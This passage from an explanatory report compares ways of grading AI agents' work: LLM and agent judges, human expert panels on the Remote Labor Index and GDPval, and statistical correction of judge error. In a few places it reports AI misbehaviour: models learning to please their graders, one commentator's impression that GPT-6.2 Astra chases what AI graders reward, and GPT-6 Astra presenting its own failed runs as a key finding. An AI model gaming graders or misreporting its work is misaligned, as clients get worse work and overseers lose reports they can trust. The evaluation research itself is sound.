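| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on one measure and last on the other. The benchmark is a company's own, and its taste judge may have odd preferences, but the result suggests that leaving out quality can change which agent looks best.

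Scores can also understate how useful agents are. Tests that are too strict reject good work. Brand and Burnham suspect that the scaffolds used in some economic benchmarks held the models back. A real user can send a patch back with a comment, but METR's agents never received such feedback. The argument that scores overstate usefulness is therefore strongest for an agent whose work people use unchanged, and weaker for one that works with somebody who can correct it.

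A buyer cannot correct scores that leave out taste by deducting a standard amount, because the right deduction varies by agent. Fable 5 kept 63% of its basic solve rate when taste counted, while GPT-5.5 kept 28%. To find the deduction for a new agent, an operator needs someone to judge a sample of the work that passed.

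## Language models as graders

Most services can't afford to pay maintainers or consultants to read every trial, so operators often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that grades another model's work. The judge receives the task, the agent's output and grading instructions, and returns a verdict that a program can record. HAL's log reader and FrontierCode's check on code quality both work this way.

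### Scoring against a rubric

In the simplest form, the judge scores one output against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. For each criterion it gives a score and a short reason, and a program adds up the scores. A rubric for Task B, the report on whether to sell water filters in Poland, might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation and gives reasons | 2 |
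| Names the main competitors and their prices, with sources | 2 |
| Estimates how many households might buy, and shows the calculation | 2 |
| Compares at least two ways of selling the filters | 2 |
| Keeps the plan within the client's budget | 2 |

Suppose a report gets all ten points. Its estimate has a source and a calculation, but the source counted households with filter jugs, and the client makes under-sink filters. The report names four competitors but misses a supermarket chain about to launch its own cheap filter. The plan stays within budget only if the first shipment sells out in three months. Someone who knew the trade might notice all these problems, but the rubric doesn't cover them.

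Good work can also score poorly on the rubric. An agent might advise the client to sell 500 filters through one online shop before deciding anything. That could be the best advice, but it would lose points for having no clear recommendation and for considering only one way of selling.

The operator can add a criterion for each mistake it thinks of, and can make the criteria for serious mistakes blocking, as FrontierCode's maintainers do. But anticipating every mistake would require doing most of the research on Poland in advance. A broad criterion like "the reasoning is sound" avoids that work, but then the judge has to recognize sound reasoning about water filters without the guidance the rubric was supposed to provide.

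Models aren't yet reliable at choosing the criteria either. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) had coding assistants design evaluations for 20 agents. Without special guidance, the assistants proposed more than 12 measures per agent and favoured response times, token counts and the like over whether the agent had done its job. Some wrote a sensible rubric but then wrote code that only counted keywords. The researchers, who work at AWS, built a tool that gives the assistant instructions and templates for evaluation, which raised the share of evaluations that ran and produced meaningful results on the first attempt from 17.5% to 65%.

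### Choosing between two outputs

A judge can also compare two outputs for the same task and pick the better one. It then doesn't have to decide what separates a 6 from a 7, and Zhou and colleagues chose this form because relative judgments tend to be more reliable than absolute ones. The drawback for a buyer is that one output always wins, even if both agents wrote bad reports on Poland.

Zhou and colleagues used comparisons to test their tool against an assistant without it. Their judge, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, compared 40 pairs of evaluations on five aspects, and three experts compared the same pairs without knowing which evaluations came from the tool. The judge chose the same overall winner as most of the experts in 39 of them. The experts preferred the new tool about 80% of the time, so a judge that always chose it would also have matched them in most cases, which makes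 the agreement less impressive.

On single aspects, the judge matched the experts 97.5% of the time when assessing whether the measures were relevant, but only 50% when choosing the better plan. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low figure to subjectivity. Yet the experts agreed with each other almost perfectly overall (0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect), so they may have seen something in the plans that the judge missed.

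### Judges that open files and run tools

An ordinary judge reads only what the harness puts in its prompt, while an *agent judge* can also open the agent's files, run its code, query a database or search the web before it grades. In Task B, an agent judge could open the source page for the market estimate and find that it is about filter jugs.

Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, tried this on 55 small AI development tasks with a total of 365 written requirements. One task was to write a script that hides words in images and saves the images in a particular folder. Three open-source coding agents, all using GPT-4o, attempted every task. Three experts then spent 58 hours checking whether each agent had met each requirement.

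Although all three experts had more than five years' experience, any two of them disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of verdicts, either because one had missed an error or because they had read an ambiguous requirement differently. They spent another 28.5 hours arguing until they agreed on every verdict, and the researchers treated this consensus as the right answer. As a check, ten other experts graded seven of the tasks, and their majority verdict matched the consensus 95% of the time.

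The table shows how often each kind of grader agreed with the consensus about each agent's work, when the judges saw the agent's files but no record of how it had worked:

| Grader | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 84% | 65% | 60% |
| Agent judge | 89% | 84% | 90% |
| One expert, on average | 89% | 85% | 86% |
| Majority of the three experts | 95% | 94% | 94% |

The LLM judge's score of 84% on MetaGPT is very weak evidence that it can grade well. MetaGPT met only 22% of the requirements, so a judge that marked every requirement as unmet would have scored 78%. OpenHands met 43%, so marking every requirement as unmet would have scored 57%, and the LLM judge scored 60%.

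The agent judge did better mainly because it read the right files. Zhuge and colleagues added its abilities one at a time and measured its agreement with the experts about OpenHands. With only a question about the requirement, agreement was 65%. It rose to 76% with a map of the project, 82% with the ability to read files, and 90% with the ability to find the files relevant to each requirement. Adding a memory of the judge's earlier verdicts was harmful, because one mistake led to others.

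The agent judge cost about $31 and took two hours. The experts took 86.5 hours, which Zhuge and colleagues priced at $15 an hour, for a total of about $1,300. Few AI experts work at that rate, so the real saving would probably be larger.

The comparison slightly favours the experts, since each helped form the consensus. But the researchers chose the judge's components by testing which combination performed best, apparently on these same tasks, so the judge might do worse on new ones. The bigger limitation for Task B is that somebody had already written down every requirement. The tasks also had 125 softer preferences, which the agreement figures don't include.

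In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agent judges on more kinds of work. They collected 516 attempts at 155 tasks in web research, file and database work, and office software, and labelled each result right or wrong. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions so the judge could inspect what the agent had left behind.

The judges were scored by F1, which combines the share of the work a judge passes that is good with the share of all good work that it passes. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 from 59 to 72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64 to 77. The gains were largest for slide presentations, at 31 and 25 points, and smallest for databases, at 2 and 6.

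Some of those starting scores are very low. Without tools, both models had an F1 below 67 on the file and database tasks, where about half the attempts succeeded. A judge that passes every attempt would score about 67 with that split.

Shi and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that their agent judges consistently beat the best ordinary judges. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 without tools, which is more than GPT-5 mini scored with them. They didn't test Gemini with tools because the budget covered only two models. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini scored 72 on low effort, 76 on medium and 74 on high. Letting the judge take more steps in the environment did help, especially when it had been allowed very few.

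A judge that runs an agent's code is itself an agent, so it needs the same resets and containment as the agents it grades.

### How judges do on hard cases

Many judges work without tools and without a known answer. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured how much this harms grading. They generated 3,808 office requests, each with a known sequence of tool calls that would fulfil it, and wrote easy, medium and hard versions of each request. The harder versions were vaguer but had the same correct sequence.

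Five models planned tool calls for the requests. Six judges then gave each plan 0, ½ or 1 on four aspects: the choice of tools, the inputs, the order, and whether the plan covered the whole request. A program scored the same four aspects by comparing the plan with the known sequence. For each aspect, the judge's agreement with the program was

agreement = 1 − |program's score − judge's score|

and the researchers averaged this over aspects and plans. A judge whose verdicts had nothing to do with the plans would get about 50%, so 80% is a weaker result than it sounds.

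Every judge's agreement fell as the requests got harder, and it fell about 1.5 times as fast when the judge couldn't see the known sequence. On hard requests without the sequence, agreement levelled off at 77–82% for all six judges, which ranged from a small open model to GPT-5.4. Agreement on these requests also varied from 69% to 85% depending on which model had written the plans. But on any one model's plans, the best and worst judges were never more than 4.3 points apart, so paying for a stronger judge would have improved agreement very little.

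Part of the explanation is that judges without the sequence were prompted to give full marks by default. If all the judges give full marks to nearly every plan, their agreement with the program depends on how good the plans are and hardly at all on which judge scores them. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, agreement rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest planners and by at most one point for the other three. They concluded that the difficulty of the task was the main cause for those three.

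Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the program rather than the judges. A vague request can have several reasonable plans, but the program accepts only one sequence. A person who checked 120 records agreed with 92.7% of the program's verdicts overall but only 82.5% of its verdicts on inputs, because the program marked down harmless extras.

The study also tested several popular ways to improve a judge:

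- *A rubric.* Asking one judge for a separate score on each aspect, instead of a free-form assessment, raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points. With another judge and a weaker planner, the gain was 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, and on hard ones the rubric did slightly worse.
- *Step-by-step reasoning.* This changed agreement by at most 0.3 points.
- *A specialised judge.* Prometheus 2, a model trained for judging, scored 20 to 30 points lower than the general-purpose models.
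- *A panel.* On hard requests without the known sequence, all six judges together scored 79.5%, while the best single judge scored 79.8%.

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. The vote stays at 80% if they all make the same mistakes, and adding more judges who also make those mistakes doesn't improve it. The six judges on this panel came from several companies but still seem to have failed on much the same plans.

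Showing the judge the known answer didn't always help. It lowered GPT-5.4's agreement by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9, mostly because they became too strict about the order of the steps. When Verma and colleagues gave Gemini the answer to a different request, its agreement on medium and hard requests was exactly the same as with the right answer. They interpret this as anchoring, meaning that the judge relies too heavily on whatever reference it sees. But a judge that compared each plan with an unrelated answer should have rejected almost every plan. It seems at least as likely that seeing any reference makes Gemini stricter. Either way, an operator who shows the judge an expert's report on Poland should check that the judge doesn't mark down other good reports for being different.

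### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked judges which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, a question with no known answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

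Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better proposal 53% of the time, about as often as they would have by chance. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why they disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9%, somebody didn't know about earlier work. Discussion can fix these problems, but it is less likely to settle the 23% of disagreements that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work, or the 21% in which researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

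The final test keeps only the 92 pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. To estimate how well an expert would do, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussions, and found 77% agreement. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

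The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it was only just better than guessing. No other model was clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

Some of the gap arises because many models focused on how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. They did this when both proposals answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, although there were only 18 of them. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

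The 77% figure applies to pairs that the researchers selected because one expert had a strong and clear preference, and experts would agree less often on ordinary pairs. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the people had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 wrote very little and couldn't search the web. The objection seems fair, since anyone about to spend four months on a project would want more time to evaluate it.

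Nobody carried out the proposals, so the experts may have been wrong about some of them. *TastyBench*, an earlier test, replaced expert opinions with a measured outcome, how quickly a paper gained citations. Models were also bad at predicting this, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a poor measure of good research.

### Bias and not knowing

A judge may go wrong because something irrelevant sways it, or because it doesn't know what good work is. Better procedure can reduce the effect of irrelevant things like these:

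| Bias | How to detect it | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Order: the judge favours whichever output it sees first, or second | Swap the outputs and ask again | Average the two verdicts |
| Length: the judge favours longer work | Pad a report without adding anything useful and see if its score rises | Tell the judge to ignore length, and test whether it does |
| Self-preference: the judge favours its own model's work | Compare its scores with those of judges from other companies | Use a different company's model as the judge |

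In Baig and colleagues' test, swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Averaging the results from both orders removes this effect. For example, if a judge gives report A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and 45% when A comes second, the average is 57.5%, a slight preference for A.

Now suppose another judge gives A 62.5% when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. The average is 50%, so removing the order bias leaves no preference between the proposals. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders for every model, and most models still did no better than chance. Those with the largest order effects also tended to be the least accurate, perhaps because a judge that can't distinguish the better proposal is more easily swayed by order.

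Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model's own work might deserve the high score the model gives it. Verma and colleagues saw signs that GPT-5.4 favoured its own plans when grading the order of the steps, one of the four aspects, but couldn't confirm it.

Judges can agree with each other and still grade poorly. Verma and colleagues' six judges agreed 92.6% of the time without the known answer and 79.1% of the time with it, because without it they gave full marks so freely. An operator who looked only at consistency would have trusted the judges more without the answer, even though they were worse at distinguishing good work from bad.

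Supplying the missing knowledge is difficult. Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' past preferences, which helped only some of the models. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked, without learning to recognise a good proposal. To find out whether a judge knows enough, an operator has to compare its grades with those of graders the operator trusts more, usually people. The operator can also use those comparisons to correct the judge's average score statistically, but not to identify which individual grades were wrong.

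A known bias becomes more harmful once agents adapt to it. *EPC* (2026), an anonymous paper, describes a way to measure this. An agent chooses among 11 ways of answering. Each time the judge prefers one, the agent uses it more often, so the agent's style gradually shifts towards the judge's preferences, sometimes on other kinds of task too. *EPC* also cautions that these measurements can go out of date within weeks, because companies update their models without notice. Its results for GPT-4o changed markedly between May and June 2026, but the samples were small and the tests reached the model through resellers, who may have made changes of their own.

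In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that training can teach models to please their grader. Such an agent might fill a market report with confident headings and dozens of citations because judges tend to reward them. A service can make this harder by keeping the judge's prompt secret and regularly comparing the outputs it rates highest with those people rate highest.

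### Is checking easier than doing?

Many people can tell that a meal is good without being able to cook it. An argument for LLM judges applies the same idea to agents:

1. It takes less ability to recognise good work than to produce it.
2. The judge is about as capable as the agent.
3. Therefore, the judge can reliably grade the agent's work.

The first premise is true of many tasks. Zhuge and colleagues' coding agents each met fewer than half of their requirements, while the agent judge correctly determined whether a requirement had been met 84% to 90% of the time. A judge can easily find a missing image or a broken script by looking in the right folder, and it can catch a false citation in Task B by opening one page.

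Omissions are harder for a judge to catch. To notice that a report has left out the supermarket chain, the judge has to know about the chain already or research Polish retailers itself. If it must do such research for every section, grading the report takes about as much work as writing it.

Checking can also be harder when the checker has less information than the person doing the work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models choose experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, while a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best human expert's score with less than half the compute, an estimated 2.3-fold advantage (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). So a model beat experts at designing experiments, even though no model came close to them at choosing between Baig and colleagues' proposals.

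The two tests used different problems and experts, and Baig and colleagues didn't test Opus 5.5, so their results aren't directly comparable. A likely reason for the contrast is that Sherburn's models could run an experiment, see it fail and try another, while the judges of proposals had to predict the outcome from a page of text. A judge could get the same feedback by carrying out the proposed research, but then grading the proposal would take as much work as doing the research.

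The second premise can also be true without supporting the conclusion. If the judge and the agent use the same model, they may make the same mistake. For example, if the agent applies figures for filter jugs to under-sink filters, the judge will probably accept them. And if the agent has learned to write for judges, its mistakes may be persuasive, and the judge has to catch all of them because one is enough to mislead the client.

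The failures of today's judges may not be permanent. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that how easily a task can be checked is a matter of degree, and that AI is improving quickly even at tasks that are hard to check. But Todd also names research taste as one of the few skills that may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

For now, an operator could split the grading of Task B between an agent judge and a human expert. The agent judge could open every source, redo the arithmetic, and check that the plan fits the client's stated budget. Someone who has sold water filters or a similar product in a new country would judge whether the client should follow the advice.

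## People as graders

A platform that uses experts to grade work, such as a report on water filters, has to find the experts, explain the job, and decide what to show them, what to hide, and how to handle disagreements between them. Two benchmarks, the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's GDPval, have done this for hundreds of pieces of work, in somewhat different ways.

### How the Remote Labor Index grades a project

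*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that professionals had already finished, mostly through Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including video, architecture, product design and data analysis. Half took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work as the reference solution.

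The people who sold these old projects to the researchers had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork. The graders are a separate group, made up of trained workers and subject experts. Three of them independently compare the agent's work with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's work is clearly worse, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and a reasonable client would accept it.
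3. A reasonable client would accept it, and it is better overall than the professional's.

The majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a similar result from testing agents on the work of Epoch AI's own staff. The best two models met 65% of the rubric items on average, yet Epoch would have rejected their work or sent it back for revision on every task. On one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

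The Remote Labor Index's graders study videos and written instructions before they start. They must judge as a reasonable client would, regardless of their own taste, and overlook any small flaw in the agent's work that the professional's work also has. The materials also list common faults in AI work, such as unreadable text in images. Graders have up to 20 minutes per project, give written reasons, and stop early if they find a flaw that makes the work unusable.

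Letting graders stop once they find a bad flaw saves a lot of time, but it also makes failing a project quicker than passing it. A platform that paid graders per project would give them a reason to look for one bad flaw and move on. Paying by the hour would avoid this, and checking graders' written reasons might too.

Graders know which work is the professional's, and their training has told them what AI faults to expect, so they may grade the agent more harshly. Labelling the professional's work does, however, show graders what a client was willing to accept. An operator could measure any bias by occasionally labelling a second freelancer's work as the agent's. This would also show how high a score can realistically go, which may be well below 100%, since the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged. If graders accepted 70% of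 the second freelancers' work, for example, an agent that scored 41% would be much closer to professional standards than it looks.

### What 94.4% agreement means

Mazeika and colleagues kept revising the instructions until graders agreed on at least 85% of a random sample. Agreement reached 94.4% with the final version. The paper doesn't give a formula with this figure, but it appears to be the percentage of matching pass-or-fail verdicts, with no correction for chance.

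Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal here because almost all the work failed. The best agent in the original study passed on 2.5% of the projects. Two graders who each passed a random 3% of the work, without looking at it, would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

The graders almost certainly weren't guessing. Some agents delivered corrupted files, or an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes, and anyone would fail those. But the 94.4% agreement rate mostly reflects agreement about bad work, so it is little evidence of whether graders agree on work that is nearly good enough.

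If the 5.6% disagreement rate is an average over pairs of graders, we can estimate how often the vote was split. In a 2–1 vote, two of the three pairs disagree, so about 8.4% of the projects had a split vote. That is roughly 20 projects per agent, while the best agent passed only six.

The researchers therefore checked every pass by hand. Two of them also regraded a random sample of 50 failed projects and found none that deserved to pass. This puts the share of wrongly failed projects below 5.8%, with 95% confidence. Even so, if the share were 5.8%, the best agent's true score would have been about 8% instead of 2.5%. The checks would catch nearly every mistaken pass but only a few mistaken failures.

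Graders also compared two agents' work and said which was closer to acceptable, or that the two were equally close. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. They picked opposite winners in only 5.9% of cases, so in most disagreements one grader saw a difference and the other didn't.

Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement on passes and failures to fall as agents improved, because obvious faults would become rarer. Chance agreement also falls as the pass rate rises toward 50%. When about 41% of the work passes, random verdicts would match only about 52% of the time, so 94% agreement would be impressive. An operator should measure agreement again whenever agents get much better, because a figure from 2025 is weak evidence of how well people can grade work from 2026.

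### From 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year

| Date | Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

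The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026) gave Fable 5's first published score, 16.1%, in *Import AI 464*. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% if it had failed the remaining 22, and passing 3 of them would give it the current 15.8%.

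*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November results from Anthropic's own published comparison. The pass rates of 21.3% and 20.8% correspond to 51 and 50 passes out of 240 projects, so Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra would have tied if one grader had changed their mind on one closely contested project.

Better models account for only part of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a graphics processor when they needed one. Each worked with a second agent that criticised its drafts until they were good enough or the pair reached the spending limit, which was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two.

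The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human graders with an agent judge that opened both pieces of work in real applications. It adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate on four earlier agents matched the human one, about 3%. On the newer agents, the judge passed far more work than people did. Its pass rate was 17.9% for GPT-5.5, compared with 6.25% from human graders, and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, compared with 8.33%. The judge still ranked the agents in nearly the same order as people did.

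According to the Center for AI Safety, the reason is that grading these projects requires skill with professional software, which agents lack. Another reason may be that the agent revises its work until an AI critic approves it, which probably removes many of the faults a second AI reviewer would detect but leaves those that both miss.

### GDPval and its model-graded version

GDPval covers more ordinary office work. OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy and picked 44 occupations in them that involve a lot of digital work. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, and OpenAI published 220 of them. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a customer. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

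Experts compare the agent's work with a professional's without being told which is which, and choose a winner or call it a tie. At least two experts grade each comparison. Hiding the source removes one kind of bias, though an experienced grader may still recognise a model's writing style. The platform can help hide the source by removing names from files and putting them all in the same format.

How the operator counts ties can change the result considerably. In scores that Brand and Burnham collected in February, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 on its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. The gap is 10 points if only wins count, but 3 points if ties count too. Brand and Burnham prefer to count ties because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's work. Counting ties also matches the Remote Labor Index, where work passes if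 it equals the professional's.

OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval. It agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, and OpenAI calls it "not a full substitute for industry expert graders". Even a small average gap can matter, because it doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes cancel out or all favour the same agents. The Remote Labor Index's judge made most of its mistakes in favour of the newest agents. An operator should therefore compare each agent's pass rate from an automated grader with its pass rate from human graders.

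GDPval-AA, a later version run by Artificial Analysis, uses only the 220 public tasks and no human graders. In February, Gemini 3 Pro judged pairs of models' outputs, and Artificial Analysis used those judgments to calculate a rating for each model. This is much cheaper, but the comparison no longer includes any professional's work. GDPval-AA can therefore show that Claude Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.2, as it did that month, but not whether either does the job as well as a person. Scores from GDPval and GDPval-AA may therefore measure different things.

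### Recruiting, pay and turnaround

An evaluation in the original Remote Labor Index study took 11.4 minutes on average. With three graders and 240 projects, each agent required about 137 hours of grading. The agents' work cost an average of $2.34 per project, while the three evaluations would have cost $8.55 even at $15 an hour. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the page with the public leaderboard, says that manual grading makes it hard to test new agents often.

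The turnaround for human grading depends on the scarcest kind of expert. Ten people could do 137 hours of grading in two working days if each could grade every project, but a person who can assess a floor plan may know nothing about music, and about 6% of the projects are musical compositions. An operator could keep a few people on call in each field, or collect several agents' work and have experts grade it in one batch.

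Task B would be slower still. If an expert needs two hours to read a market-entry report and check its main claims, 100 reports with three readers each would take 600 hours per agent, or $60,000 at $100 an hour. A service with that budget might do better to have experts grade 30 reports carefully than skim 100.

Experience alone doesn't make someone a good grader. Before hiring, an operator could give candidates a few reports that a trusted panel has already judged, and compare their verdicts with the panel's. Most of these reports should be borderline cases, since nearly anyone can reject a corrupted file. The operator could later mix such reports into the ordinary workload to check whether graders have become careless.

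### Experts, voters and clients

Votes from ordinary users cost far less than hired experts' grades. Chatbot Arena's visitors vote without pay, and Arena's Agent Mode, from June 2026, lets users vote on agents too. Unlike a hired expert, these voters know what they wanted when they typed the request. They can tell whether an answer is clear, whether it addresses their problem, and whether the agent was annoying to work with.

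People are much worse at noticing hidden faults than visible ones. One Remote Labor Index project asks for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Graders had to open the model to discover this, and someone who compared only the pictures might well have voted for the submission.

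In another project, Fable 5 designed an engagement ring that looked much better than earlier agents' attempts. The Center for AI Safety still judged it unprofessional because of the simple rounded prongs that held the stone. Few people outside the jewellery trade would notice this fault, and collecting more votes wouldn't help if nearly all the voters missed it.

Public voting also covers only the work that visitors bring. People seldom visit a website to get a market-entry report, and those who do may not want to show their company's plans to strangers.

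Experts can miss things too. A consultant who knows Polish retail might spot the supermarket chain that the water-filter report left out, but wouldn't know how much the owners can bear to lose. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about what GDPval does to make experts think like a paying customer instead of judging on appearances. Graders for the Remote Labor Index are told to imagine a reasonable client, which probably helps, but they have no money of their own at stake.

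The person who will use the work is often the best-informed grader. Epoch AI tested agents on its own tasks, so it could apply the standards it sets for its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met them. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, but that benchmark uses different tasks and a different standard. Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so its test leans towards work that agents still can't do. Other employers may also have different requirements.

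For Task B, a shared service could ask experts to check the facts and reasoning, and then ask a few people who run small manufacturing firms whether they would act on the advice. Visitors' votes would be more useful for something like a travel assistant, where the user can easily recognise a good result.

### When qualified graders disagree

The Center for AI Safety labels its human verdicts "ground truth" when it compares them with the automated judge's. The label is fair for the fake bathroom picture, because anyone who opens the 3D model can confirm the problem. But a verdict on a logo or a market-entry report is only what particular people decided, with particular instructions and limited time.

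Suppose three consultants grade a water-filter report, and two accept it while one rejects it. The report passes by majority vote, just as it would if all three had accepted it, but whether it should pass depends on why the third consultant objected.

When one of three graders disagrees with the other two, she may have found an error, such as the market estimate based on filter jugs, because only she opened the source. In that case the majority is wrong, and the other two change their votes when they see the page. Graders should therefore vote separately, then read each other's reasons and have a chance to revise. The three experts in Zhuge and colleagues' study spent about a third of their total time settling disagreements.

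Or she may have different taste in business risks. All three have read the same pages and accept the same figures, but she thinks a family firm shouldn't stake a year's profit on a new country, while the others think the opportunity is worth it. The verdict then depends on who happens to be on the panel. If 60% of qualified consultants would accept the report, a random panel of three would pass it with probability

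0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

so about a third of panels would fail it. A panel of 101 would pass it about 98% of the time. That makes the verdict much more repeatable, but it also hides the fact that four consultants in ten would have advised the client to reject the report. Publishing the split would keep that visible.

The third possibility is that the client's brief was unclear. It asked which shops should sell the filters, and the report recommended selling only online. Two consultants counted a website as a shop and one didn't. None of them made a mistake, and the agent couldn't have known which reading the client intended. The operator should correct the brief and run the trial again, because either a pass or a fail would be weak evidence about the agent. Mazeika and colleagues dealt with a related problem in fewer than 20 of their projects, where the professional's work included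 features that the brief didn't ask for. They added a note asking graders to ignore those features.

An operator can find out why graders disagree by asking each one to point to the passage in the report that decided their vote and the sentence in the brief that makes it matter. If one grader points to a fact that the others missed, somebody made an error. If they interpret the same sentence of the brief differently, the brief needs rewriting. If they agree on the facts and on what the brief requires but still vote differently, the cause is probably taste. The operator can also give graders the same report again a few months later. A grader who changes their vote and can't explain why was probably unsure both times.

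## Combining many machine judgments with a few human ones

Having experts grade every trial costs too much, and model judges make too many mistakes to grade alone. An operator can instead have a model judge grade every trial and experts grade a small sample of the same trials. Comparing the two sets of grades on that sample shows how far off the judge's average is, so the operator can correct it.

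### How a judge's errors change the score

Let p be an agent's true success rate, meaning the share of its work that trusted human graders would pass. Suppose the judge passes a share s of the good work and fails a share c of the bad work. The score it reports, q, includes the good work it rightly passes and the bad work it wrongly passes:

q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

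*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces this correction to a 1978 method that medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Errors like these can reverse a ranking:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (p) | 40% | 45% |
| Good work the judge passes (s) | 90% | 90% |
| Bad work the judge fails (c) | 80% | 95% |
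| Score the judge reports (q) | 48% | 43% |

The judge passes a fifth of A's bad work but only a twentieth of B's, perhaps because A writes more persuasively. More trials would only make the operator more confident in the wrong ranking. If the operator uses the judge's error rates for each agent separately, the formula recovers the true success rates of 40% for A and 45% for B. If the operator uses the average c of 87.5% for both, the formula gives 46% for A and 40% for B, which still ranks A above B.

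*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a case in which the ranking reverses. Suppose an operator uses an older model's answers as the key for a yes-or-no test, and the new models get everything right that the older one did, plus some more. Each additional right answer disagrees with the key and is marked wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. A high agreement rate is little protection against misranking, because a judge that agrees with people 90% of the time can still give one agent an average score 10 points too high and another an average 10 points too low.

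The formula works badly when the judge is weak, because s + c − 1 is then close to zero. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) measured this quantity at 0.41 for choices between chatbot answers and 0.05 for whether code was correct. Dividing by 0.05 turns a one-point error in q into a 20-point error in p. The operator must also estimate s and c from human grades, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this takes substantially more grades as the judge gets closer to chance.

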